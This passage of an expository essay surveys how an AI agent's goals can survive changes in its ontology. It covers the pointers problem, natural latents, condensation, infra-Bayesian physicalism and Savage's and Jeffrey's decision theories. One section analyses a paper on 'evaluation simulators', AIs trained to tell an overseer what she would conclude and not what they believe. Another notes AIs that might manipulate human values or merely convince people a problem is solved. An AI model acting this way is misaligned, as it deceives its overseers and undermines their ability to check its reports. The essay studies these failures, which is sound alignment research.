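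That option is available only to an agent that has something earlier to return to, such as a feeling about warmth. A robot whose entire goal is a number for each quantity of caloric has nothing of the kind. The agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* is in a similar position if it searches its model for John Smith and finds nothing that fits. De Blanc's algorithm can't handle this case either. Each column of B must add up to 1, so the algorithm translates every new state into a mixture of old states, even if the old states described nothing real.

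*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one. It distinguishes simple reductions, cases where one thing has several possible realisations, and cases where the two ontologies are incommensurable, and it adds a group of problems about context. Heat, chili peppers and caloric support this view, since a method that handles heat well may be useless for caloric.

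### Does learning change what an agent wants?

The orthogonality thesis, popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The obliqueness thesis, from 2024, rejects a strong version of this idea without claiming that all intelligent agents end up with the same goal. One of its arguments is that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, while a utility function is most naturally expressed in a particular ontology. Since there is no satisfactory way to translate the function into a new ontology, gains in intelligence will tend to change the goal as well. On this view, an agent's values cannot be neatly separated from its beliefs.

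Critics reply that people who learn physics keep their ordinary goals. A commenter on Wei Dai's post says that learning apples are made of atoms doesn't make them difficult to eat. Students who learn quantum mechanics still want friends and dinner, even though it is an enormous change of ontology.

Dai's explanation weakens this reply. He thinks people keep their everyday ontology, in which they themselves, other people and ordinary objects are basic, and consult physics only when they need it. A physics student deciding what to eat does not assign values to quantum fields. Her case is good evidence that an agent can keep its goals by keeping its old ontology alongside the new one, but since she never translated her goals into the new ontology, it is not evidence that goals survive translation.

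Dai calls this arrangement clever but doubts that it would work if people could someday have many copies of themselves or merge into groups. Somebody who wants to survive normally needs only the label "me" in her model of the world. If there were two copies of her, the label would fit both, and knowing more physics would not help her decide whether losing one of them was a loss. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes the usual examples because it is fairly obvious what people would want in them. Apples, heat and diamonds all fit this description, so we may find them easy more because of how authors choose examples than because of the problem itself.

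How much an ontology changes is also a poor guide to how much the goal changes. Dai does not count losing faith in God as a severe crisis, since the rest of the believer's ontology stays the same. But if her main aim in life was to please God, this small change removes the object of her goal, whereas a larger change, such as learning quantum mechanics, can leave a goal like making tea intact. Another commenter on his post points out that learning that something one values isn't real is much harder than learning that it isn't fundamental.

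The argument from ontology is therefore too weak to establish the obliqueness thesis. An agent that refines its ontology can keep its goal exactly by ignoring the new distinctions, and an agent with memory to spare can keep its old ontology as an extra layer, so intelligence doesn't force the goal to change. Whether intelligence tends to change goals depends on how agents handle new ontologies, and the argument includes no measurements of this. It does show that evidence alone can't settle how to continue a goal in a new ontology. For example, the robot that learns about mould has at least four consistent options, and learning more about fungi wouldn't determine which one to choose.

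A clear test of whether two goals are the same would help resolve the dispute. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes a goal's form, such as a reward function, from its meaning, which in the paper's main example is a preference over policies, or ways of behaving. Two reward functions have the same meaning if they lead to the same preferences. One might therefore say that a translation preserves the goal if the agent still ranks all its policies in the same order.

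But this test works only if the agent's beliefs stay the same. In another of Abel and Ho's examples, a runner who wants to avoid injury learns that stretching helps, and adds it to her training. This changes her ranking of policies but not her goal. A change of ontology also alters beliefs, so a new ranking of policies could come from the new beliefs, a faulty translation, or both. On this point, the defenders of obliqueness are right that beliefs and values are hard to separate.

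One could instead check whether each outcome has the same value under the old goal and the new one. After a refinement, the agent can do this itself, because the function r maps each new description to the corresponding old one. After a replacement, the agent has no such function, and only someone outside the world who knew how both ontologies describe every outcome could make the comparison.

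## Can a goal refer to things the agent does not fully represent?

An agent too small to describe every outcome separately can still hold a short rule that assigns a value to each one. Suppose the agent consists of a few hundred squares of a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid that runs for 1,000 steps. The rule "count the live squares in the final grid" gives a number to each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, one for each starting grid.

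If the agent's goal is whatever function the rule picks out, the goal can give different values to two histories that the agent describes in the same way. Such a goal does not have the form g(φ(w)), because the agent represents the rule and not the histories the rule applies to.

The agent can even act on this goal without knowing the total. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live squares stays as it is until something disturbs it. An agent that builds one in an empty part of the grid adds four to the final count, whether the total is 300 or 3,000. It only has to compare its options, and whatever is the same under every option cancels out.

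The agent still has to estimate what its options will do. It can't see the whole grid, so it may not know that a glider is about to hit its block. For some rules, no algorithm can find the value of every pattern. One example is the rule "1 if the pattern eventually dies out, 0 otherwise" on an infinite grid. This rule still gives every pattern a definite value, since each one either dies out or doesn't.

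The agent also has to connect the words of the rule to the world. Somebody who programs a Game of Life knows exactly what "live square" means, because the program directly represents live squares. An agent inside the grid may think in terms of blocks and gliders and may never have discovered squares. The rule "Count the apricots on the plate" is as short as the rule about squares, but "apricot" is not a term in the laws of physics.

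### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from two facts about human values that are hard to reconcile. The inputs to those values can't be complete physical states of the world, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. The inputs also aren't people's own estimates of the world, because someone who wants her friends to be happy doesn't just want them to look happy to her.

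Wentworth concludes that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's models of the world. These variables include trees, cars and other people, which a person infers from the light and sound that reach her. She may never learn what state some of these things are in. If a friend went missing ten years ago, she can want him to have had a happy life even if she never finds out whether he did. She can also care about strangers she will never think about, because she works out the details of her model only when a decision depends on them.

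The difficulty arises when another agent, such as an AI system, tries to help her. The pointers problem is to find out which variables in the AI's model, or in the world, correspond to the latent variables in her model, and what "correspond" means. The AI may predict badly if it uses her model, but if it uses its own, her values may have no defined inputs.

An AI that ignores the problem can learn the wrong goal. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she notices a mass grave in a news photograph, but she can't notice graves that no picture shows. The AI may conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but she would have to foresee their effects, and some actions may not fit her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering might not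 have fitted a premodern thinker's. The AI can't learn all her values from her behaviour either, because it reveals nothing about how much she values the happiness of people her choices never affect.

Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, or have a concept of a perpetual motion machine. Wentworth thinks other concepts, such as "tree", do correspond to something. An alien with a very different model could still recognise trees as a pattern, because examining one tree gives information about other trees.

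### When the variable is only a convenience

Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), distinguishes this mismatch of ontologies from related difficulties. One is that people lack the processing power to evaluate their own values properly. Another is that an AI that is still uncertain about human values may have an incentive to manipulate them.

His main example of mismatch is depression. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition behind the symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. A latent variable can make a model shorter and faster even if nothing in the world corresponds to it. People may then come to care about a variable they introduced for convenience.

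Demski imagines people who cannot grasp the network of symptoms, and an AI whose model contains the network but no variable for depression. The people want the AI to eliminate depression. The AI would fail if it merely convinced them that it had done so, and it would be less effective if it adopted their cruder model. Wentworth's approach is to look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists. When there isn't one, he would prefer an AI that fails gracefully to one that uses the best translation available.

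He suggests taking the perspective of the people who want help. They can trust the AI's estimates of depression over their own if, according to their own model, the AI's are more accurate, just as they might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression.

The AI has to aim at the truth rather than at people's opinions. Suppose a woman is judging whether a friend is depressed. She believes that she is right 70% of the time, that the AI is right 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. She should expect the AI to agree with her only 68% of the time (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3), so an AI that aimed at agreement would do better by copying her mistakes.

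This proposal lets an AI help people without sharing their ontology. But if depression isn't a real hidden condition, there may be no fact for the estimates to track. Demski accepts that people would then decide what counts as a more accurate model. Their goal would refer to whatever they would accept as a better account of depression, so a persuasive but bad account could mislead them.

Demski also strengthens the ghost example, because the happiness of ghosts that don't exist seems at first not to matter. He imagines people who explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the wishes of their ancestors' ghosts. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts could keep these values without the explanation, give them up and live for pleasure and beauty, or try to work out which of them she would have come to hold anyway. An AI might predict her first reaction perfectly, but she might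 not trust that reaction and might want time to think.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its latent variable has a counterpart in another agent's model. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Call Alice's Λ and Bob's Λ′. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

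- **Mediation:** given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) · P(x₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

For example, suppose there are two equally common types of trick coin. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Somebody picks a coin at random and flips it 1,000 times in the morning (X₁) and 1,000 times in the afternoon (X₂). Let Λ be the coin's type. Given the type, the morning's flips provide no further information about the afternoon's, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds almost exactly, because either batch reveals the type with near certainty. Before any flips, there is one bit of uncertainty about the type. A single flip leaves 0.47 bits on average, three flips leave 0.14, and 1,000 flips leave practically none.

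Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is natural and Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition, then Λ is a function of Λ′:

Λ = h(Λ′).

Bob's variable might record the coin's type and the year it was minted, or it might be the complete list of the morning's flips. Either way, one can work out the type from it, because Bob's variable has to account for everything the two batches have in common, including the type.

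No weaker condition on Λ would be enough. X₁ meets the mediation condition, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. Bob could therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. If Alice wants a guarantee for every choice Bob might make, her variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

A utility function u(Λ) in Alice's model therefore translates without loss to u(h(Λ′)) in Bob's, where h maps Bob's variable Λ′ to Alice's variable Λ. The translated goal ignores any distinctions in Bob's model that Alice's lacks. If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other.

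The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the coin may have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the variable of interest is the median of the first 1,000 flips, which shows whether heads or tails were in the majority. Knowing a second batch of 1,000 flips leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. Their theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, and the actual figure is about 0.04 bits. The exact bias isn't a natural latent, though, since 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin determine its bias only to within about 0.03.

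Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose we flip the trick coin once in the morning and once in the afternoon. All four combinations of heads and tails are possible, so anything we can determine from either flip alone, with the same answer every time, must be a constant. A constant doesn't explain why the flips tend to match, so there is no exact natural latent. Depression may not be a natural latent for a similar reason. If neither a person's sleep nor her mood is enough to show whether she is depressed, the redundancy condition fails and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

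Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and on what to predict about them, but an agent that changes its ontology usually does so because its old predictions were wrong. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the old and new theories need to agree only about the two parts in question, as general relativity and Newtonian gravity agree in the right limit.

Redundancy is a more serious restriction for goals about hidden things. If X₁ and X₂ are pictures from two cameras, a natural latent is something one can read off either picture, so it can't distinguish an apricot from a photograph that produces the same pictures. If X₁ and X₂ are instead the atoms in two halves of the object, a natural latent may well distinguish fruit from paper. The theorem allows this choice. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, X₁ and X₂ are the microscopic states of two distant regions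 of a gas, and the natural latent is the temperature. But both agents then need accurate beliefs about atoms that neither of them observes. One can use the theorem to translate a goal from one model to another, but it doesn't show that either model is right about what is on the plate.

### Condensation

Levine presents natural latents and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation as first answers to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express. A natural latent is a single variable, while condensation covers many concepts that apply to overlapping parts of the world.

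*Elementary Condensation* explains the theory with a text of three words. Each concept has a scope, the set of words it is about. The scope of "the topic is animals" might be all three words, while the scope of "the second word is 'dog'" is only the second. The concepts whose scope includes a word must together contain enough information to rebuild that word.

Condensation then scores the arrangement by adding up, for each set of words, the information in all the concepts that bear on at least one of them, and comparing the total with the information in the words. The total can't be smaller, and in a good arrangement it is only slightly larger for every set. *Condensation and Relevance* contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation sorts the information so that answering a typical question requires only a small part of it.

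In the trick coin example, the coin's type takes 1 bit, and each batch of 1,000 flips takes about 469 more bits once the type is known. One arrangement has a concept for the type, whose scope is both batches, and a separate concept for the remaining details of each batch. Answering a question about the morning's flips then requires 470 bits, which is the minimum. Another arrangement puts all 939 bits into a single concept, which is just as compact overall, but answering the same question requires all 939.

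According to *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, Eisenstat proves that two perfectly scoring arrangements must agree in that each concept in one, together with all the concepts of wider scope above it, is a function of the corresponding group in the other, and vice versa. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case, with one shared concept at the top.

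A perfect score requires that each item in a concept's scope be enough on its own to determine the concept. In the summary's example of 36 points in four clusters, one point gives only a fairly good estimate of its cluster's centre. When scores are imperfect, some information about a concept may end up in neighbouring concepts, so recovering it may require a slightly larger group of concepts. Condensation extends the guarantee from one variable to a whole hierarchy, but, like natural latents, it has difficulty with things that leave few traces.

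### Asking an agent that knows more

A person who can't observe what she cares about might ask an AI that knows more. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI to answer honestly about variables its developers can't observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the AI considers most probable. They prove that honest and truthful answers coincide if the AI is capable enough and has enough information, so rewarding correct answers looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

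But an AI can learn something else from the same rewards. Suppose an owner trains a robot to say whether apricots are sound, and she cuts each one open to check its answer, so her feedback is always correct. After training, she sees only the skin. A robot that reports its own belief and a robot that reports what she would conclude from the evidence available to her give the same answers throughout training, but their answers differ afterwards when an apricot has mould inside and a perfect skin. Friedl and colleagues call the robot that reports her conclusion an "evaluation simulator".

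Their main theorem concerns training methods that do not favor any AI system over another if both perform optimally in the training situations. Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator even if the training feedback is perfect, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn to predict them, every optimal AI is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the owner marks every apricot that has a supermarket sticker as sound, the robot must call all of them sound to get the best score. Mistakes that the robot can't predict need not have this effect.

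The theorem about learnable mistakes further assumes that the AI makes one decision, that its answer affects only its score, and that no single policy is optimal under all circumstances. It holds for almost all such problems. Both theorems also assume a "robustly capable" AI, meaning one that chooses an optimal policy for every situation in the relevant range, which no real system does.

Friedl and colleagues show that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty if nothing else about the training method favours an honest AI. The main theorem follows fairly directly from that assumption, because training may then produce any of the systems that do equally well in it. The word "impossibility" in the title could mislead, since the paper doesn't show that training can't produce an honest AI, or even that an evaluation simulator is likely. The practical question is whether real training methods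 favour honest systems or simulators. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback.

They assume that the developers and the AI use the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that this sets the pointers problem aside when they ask what an honest answer would be if a question concerned a variable with no counterpart in the AI's model. Even having a counterpart would not make the AI honest. A robot's model may contain a variable that exactly matches its owner's concept of mould, and the robot may still tell her only what she would have concluded herself.

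### Goals about computations

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), by Vanessa Kosoy with Alexander Appel, defines goals in terms of computer programs. The set of possible programs is the same in every hypothesis, even when physics consists of atoms in one and fields in another. The agent's loss (the negative of its utility) depends on which programs the physical world runs and what they output.

To apply such a goal, the agent has to work out from a physical hypothesis which programs the world runs. In Kosoy's theory, a hypothesis covers both physical states and the outputs of programs, because the agent doesn't know all the outputs in advance. Consider a program that outputs 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis, a certain lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. A different output would have meant a different physical state, so the theory counts the program as running. Under another hypothesis,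 the lamp is on whatever the output is, and nothing else in the world depends on the output, so the world need not be running the program. Kosoy's "bridge transform" is a mathematical operation that extends this test to all programs and physical states at once.

The agent is itself a program, so the same test locates the agent wherever the world runs that program. The agent needs no fixed boundary with input and output channels. Its goal also still applies under a different physics, since it isn't defined in terms of atoms or fields. But the designer has to express what she wants in terms of programs. This may be feasible if she cares about minds and minds are computations. It is much less clear which program has to run for an apricot to be on a plate.

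Another drawback of the theory is that running an additional program can never make the world worse. Kosoy calls this the monotonicity principle, and it follows from how the agent handles uncertainty. The test can show that the world must be running a program, but it can't rule out that the world is also running others. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. If it disliked a program, that program would run in the worst case whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no reason to try to prevent it from running.

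Suppose one program computes a happy version of somebody's life and another computes a painful version. The agent's loss could be 0 if the happy version runs, 0.5 if only the painful version runs, and 1 if neither does. This agent prefers a happy life to a painful one, but it prefers a painful life to none. The designer could make it indifferent between a painful life and none, but she could not make it prefer none, however terrible the pain. Most people would prefer a world without torture to one with it, so the principle excludes a common human value. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) reformulates the theory without the principle, which suggests that the restriction comes from Kosoy's original formalism and not from the idea of defining goals on computations.

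## Does a rational agent need complete outcomes at all?

A utility function on outcomes presupposes that complete outcomes exist, even if no agent can list them. Two theories of rational choice differ on whether complete outcomes are necessary. Leonard Savage's theory, the standard one in economics, starts from descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant. Richard Jeffrey's theory, which has more followers among philosophers, starts from the propositions an agent can consider, none of which has to be complete.

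### Grand worlds and small worlds

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) describes a choice in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed, and a consequence is anything that may happen to the person choosing. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl leads to a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good and to no omelet in the state where it is rotten. The other possible acts are breaking it into a saucer first and throwing it away.

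Savage proves that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, she ranks acts by expected utility. Her preferences determine the probability of every set of states and the utility of every consequence, except for the utility scale and its zero point. A state and an act together settle everything she cares about, so each such pair amounts to a complete outcome.

Savage's examples of worlds range from a single egg to the exact and entire history of the universe. He was tempted to use the history of the universe for every choice, but thought it too vague. His ideal was still one enormous decision, made in a "grand world", in which a person chooses how to live by comparing plans that cover every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a demand on people, who cannot even plan a picnic or a game of chess that way. In practice, people divide the grand decision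 into "small worlds" in which they can compare plans this way. He could not state general rules for choosing a small world.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that economists apply Savage's theory everywhere, even though Savage called it "preposterous" to use it outside a small world. But on the page Binmore cites, Savage uses the word for the principle of planning everything in advance when it is carried to extremes, and he goes on to defend the principle as the right thing to study. Binmore is still right that the theory assumes a person who has already thought through everything she might learn.

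A small world merges states of a larger one. For somebody who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state. In the world of all twelve eggs, it is a set of 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, one for each way the other eleven eggs could be good or rotten.

Small-world consequences are coarse too. In Savage's example, Jones chooses between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. Each is a consequence in the small world, but the convertible's worth depends on whether Jones gets a long vacation somewhere warm, whether anyone in his family falls ill, and whether prices rise, so in the grand world it is an act with uncertain consequences. Savage calls a consequence an idealization that "can perhaps never be well approximated".

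### One event, several probabilities

This coarseness can distort the probabilities in a small world. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny year and a rainy year are equally likely. A convertible is worth 9 to him in a sunny year and 3 in a rainy one, so it is worth 6 on average. Winning nothing is worth 0, so a ticket that wins the convertible only if the year is sunny is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5.

We can also describe his situation as a small world in which "the convertible" is a single consequence with a single utility. Jones is indifferent between the sunny-year ticket and a ticket that wins the car in any weather if a wheel of fortune stops in a marked section covering 75% of its rim, because both have an expected utility of 4.5 (0.75 × 6 for the wheel ticket). Within this small world, his preferences therefore imply a probability of 0.75 for a sunny year.

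If the prize is an umbrella worth 1 in a sunny year and 4 in a rainy one, the same reasoning gives a sunny year a probability of 0.2. With a cash prize that is worth the same in any weather, it gives 0.5. Savage's general formula for the small-world probability of an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the grand-world probability, g and h are two small-world consequences with h better than g, and E is the average value in the grand world.

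Jones doesn't choose badly in any of these small worlds. Savage found that the average value of a small-world consequence always works as its utility. The calculation above shows that this is because the errors in the probability and the utility cancel out. But they wouldn't cancel out if Jones used the probability elsewhere. For example, if he used 0.75 to price a cash bet on sunshine, he would pay too much.

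Savage calls a small world that satisfies his postulates a pseudo-microcosm, and a microcosm if its probabilities also match those of the grand world. They match only if the average difference in value between any two consequences is the same in every event. Jones cannot detect a mismatch from his preferences within one small world, since those preferences satisfy all the postulates. He could detect it in a small world where the prizes include both a convertible and an umbrella, because he would rather bet on sun to win the convertible and on rain to win the umbrella. This violates the postulate that the prize must not affect which event a person prefers to bet on.

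The obvious remedy, describing consequences more finely, for instance as "a convertible in a sunny year", conflicts with Savage's framework. His acts can attach any consequence to any state, but nobody can have a convertible in a sunny year if the year is rainy. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, discusses a similar difficulty with health insurance. Money may be worth more to a person when she is sick, because she has to pay for help, or less, because she enjoys it less. To find consequences whose value doesn't depend on her health, she would have to specify how much support she would get from friends, family, charities and the state, as well as her state of mind. Bradley notes that people can rarely do this.

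Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and holds that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences in them. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a person's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and he thinks other arguments are sometimes more convincing. Savage himself considered coarse descriptions a practical necessity, but he kept the grand world as the standard and counted any disagreement with it as an error.

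### Desirability without worlds

Jeffrey's theory, which Ethan Bolker axiomatized, assigns both probability and desirability to propositions, instead of using separate objects for states, consequences and acts. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example "I have a refreshing swim with friends". How desirable this is depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad the cramp would be depends on how likely she is to drown. Every proposition's desirability is an average of the desirabilities of more specific propositions, and the averaging never has to reach a final level.

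If X and Y cannot both be true, then

V(X or Y) = [P(X) · V(X) + P(Y) · V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)],

where P is probability and V is desirability. Suppose X has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and Y has probability 0.3 and desirability 0. The desirability of "X or Y" is then (2 + 0) / 0.5 = 4. Somebody who learned that one of the two was true, without learning which, would think X 40% likely, and 40% of 10 is 4.

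The averaging axiom behind this formula is stated without numbers. It requires only that the agent rank "X or Y" between X and Y if she prefers one to the other, and level with both if she is indifferent between them.

Jeffrey's theory suits coarse descriptions well. The robot that knew nothing of mould assigned the same number to fresh apricots whether they came from the bowl or from the crate of old fruit. The theory treats "I serve a fresh apricot from the crate" and "I serve a fresh apricot from the bowl" as separate propositions, so the first can have a desirability of 3 and the second 9, even if the robot has no word for mould. The robot still has to learn the 3 from something, such as its owner's complaints.

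Bolker's representation theorem states when preferences among propositions fit the formula. The agent must have a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of all the propositions except the impossible one. The ranking must also satisfy the averaging and impartiality axioms.

The impartiality axiom concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, and C is less desirable than either. If A is more probable than B, "A or C" is better than "B or C", because A gets more weight relative to C than B does. So if the two combinations are equally good, A and B must be equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer whichever C the agent uses. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that explaining this axiom requires the theory it belongs to, but he adds that Savage's corresponding postulate has the same defect.

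The theorem also requires the propositions to form a complete atomless Boolean algebra. In a Boolean algebra, the agent can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not". The algebra is complete if she can join any collection of propositions with "or", even an infinite one, and atomless if she can divide every possible proposition into more specific ones. A complete outcome would be a possible proposition that nobody could divide further. The theorem therefore excludes complete outcomes from the things an agent ranks, which is stronger than making them unnecessary.

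However, complete outcomes can be reconstructed from such an algebra. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, point out that the algebra has essentially only one possible structure. Its propositions correspond to regions of a line one unit long, with regions treated as identical if they differ only by a set of length zero. By a standard theorem of measure theory, some function on the points of the line has an average over each region equal to that region's desirability. The points can then be treated as complete outcomes, and the function as a utility function on them. But changing the function's value at any single point changes no desirability, so the agent doesn't need the value of any single outcome.

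A more serious difficulty for embedded agents is that Bolker's theorem, though it does not require the agent to describe complete outcomes, requires infinitely many incomplete ones. Its algebra is atomless and therefore infinite, whereas an agent with limited memory has only finitely many descriptions and eventually reaches cells it cannot divide. Mongin and Baccelli mention versions of the theorem for finite algebras, but these prove only that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist, not how far preferences determine them.

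### How far preferences fix the numbers

Even with an infinite algebra, preferences determine less in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's. Set the desirability of the proposition that is always true to 0. A pair P and V then represents the same preferences as the pair

P′(A) = P(A) · [cV(A) + 1] and V′(A) = aV(A) / [cV(A) + 1],

where a is positive and c is any number that keeps cV(A) + 1 positive for every A.

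For example, adding a third proposition, Z, with probability 0.5 and desirability −4, makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the average desirability 0. With a = 1 and c = 0.1, the formulas give the second pair of columns below. This transformation is allowed as long as no proposition has a desirability of −10 or less.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 |
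| X or Y | 0.5 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.86 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Y or Z | 0.8 | −2.5 | 0.6 | −3.33 |
| Z | 0.5 | −4 | 0.3 | −6.67 |

Both pairs rank the propositions in the same order, but Z is more probable than X under P and less probable than X under P′. Someone who thinks Z likely and mildly bad has the same preferences as someone who thinks it less likely and worse. An agent's preferences among propositions may therefore not determine which of two events it considers more probable.

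Savage's theory determines more because it requires more preferences. According to Broome, it uses preferences over gambles that attach any consequence to any state, including causally impossible ones, such as a gamble in which tomorrow's weather depends on a coin toss.

There are two known ways to make the probabilities in Jeffrey's theory unique. One is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower limit, which leaves 0 as the only permissible value of c. Mongin and Baccelli find this assumption artificial and object that it constrains the numbers rather than the preferences behind them. The other, due to the philosopher James Joyce, is to start with both preferences and judgements about which propositions are more probable. Mongin and Baccelli point out that this gives up the traditional aim of deriving probabilities from preferences alone. That seems a small loss if we want to describe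 an agent's goal, since we can assume the agent has beliefs without deriving them from its choices.

### The case against utility functions on worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, an agent's preferences are a function from worlds to numbers, and a program can compute that function to any desired precision. If the agent cares about beauty, for example, the function has to include a way to detect beauty from an arrangement of quarks.

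Demski proposes to start from the agent instead. The agent infers both tables and quarks from experience, so it can assign probabilities and desirabilities to propositions about tables directly, without deriving them from physics. He finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

His main example concerns computability. Somebody gets a utility of 10 if she pushes a button on any day, and −10 if she never pushes it. One can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day she pushes the button and a 0 on every other day. Suppose a program reads a thousand 0s and outputs −10. It would give the same output for a world in which she pushes the button on day 1,001, where the correct answer is 10. A program that waits for a 1 before answering would never finish if she never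 pushes the button. So no program can compute this utility function, although the preference seems easy to understand.

An agent that assigns values to propositions needs only to keep its expectations up to date. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that she never pushes the button, 1/4 that she pushes it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. The expected utility is 0. After n days without a push, the probability that she will ever push it is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). This is 1/3 after one day and 1/9 after three, giving expected utilities of about −3.3 and −7.8. These calculations take only simple arithmetic, although no program can compute the utility of every world. If the agent itself controls the button, it pushes it at once.

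Kosoy shows in a review of the essay that this depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose a machine picks a computer program at random by tossing coins, then pushes the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day. But the probability that the machine ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, known as Chaitin's constant. No algorithm can compute this constant, so the expected utility is uncomputable too. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather researchers understood the computable ones first.

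Demski's preferred version of his proposal relies on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to claims before one can prove or refute them. The agent can update its expectations in any way that a bettor cannot too easily exploit. He concedes that if waiting brings some benefit, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually push it. He regards this as a possible alignment problem that needs some further kind of feedback.

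In her other replies, Kosoy agrees that ontological crises are a real problem but says Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions or how observations should change their desirability. This criticism is fair, since an agent that replaces its concept of an apricot still has to decide which of its new propositions gets the old desirability. Kosoy adds that utility functions can survive a change of ontology, as they do in her infra-Bayesian physicalism, though she acknowledges that this theory has drawbacks, chiefly the monotonicity principle.

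In a later comment, Demski says that he combined three separate points into a false dichotomy for illustration. The points are that beliefs can be assigned to events without worlds, that utilities can be too, and that uncomputable utilities look less strange when they are assigned this way. The button example supports only the third point, because someone who believes in utility functions on worlds can drop the requirement that they be computable. The stronger part of Demski's case is that an agent never has to evaluate a complete world to choose.

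### An agent that models itself

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) argue in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* that an agent which is part of the world, and knows it, fits Jeffrey's theory better than Savage's. They propose two requirements for a theory of such agents:

- **Richness:** the theory covers every proposition that the agent can consider, including propositions about itself.
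- **Austerity:** the theory covers only events that the agent considers possible.

Savage's theory fails the richness requirement because it separates acts from states. The agent has probabilities for states but none for "I will pick up the pen". The theory is therefore dualistic in much the same way as AIXI. In Jeffrey's theory, "I will pick up the pen" is one proposition among others, and the agent can assign it a probability and a desirability.

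Savage's theory also fails the austerity requirement, because its theorem requires a ranking of every function from states to consequences. The omelet example has two states and six consequences, so there are 6² = 36 functions, and the cook can carry out three of them. One of the other 33 produces a six-egg omelet if the last egg is rotten and ruins the five good eggs if the last egg is good. The cook has to rank this act too, although no way of handling the egg could have both results.

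A commenter on the post replies that Savage's theory can also meet the richness requirement if one stretches the terms "state", "action" and "consequence". This is probably true, but the theory then no longer fits the simple picture of a person choosing a row in a table. The commenter also suspects that Jeffrey's theory demands more, because the agent has to supply a more structured and theory-laden set of objects to rank.

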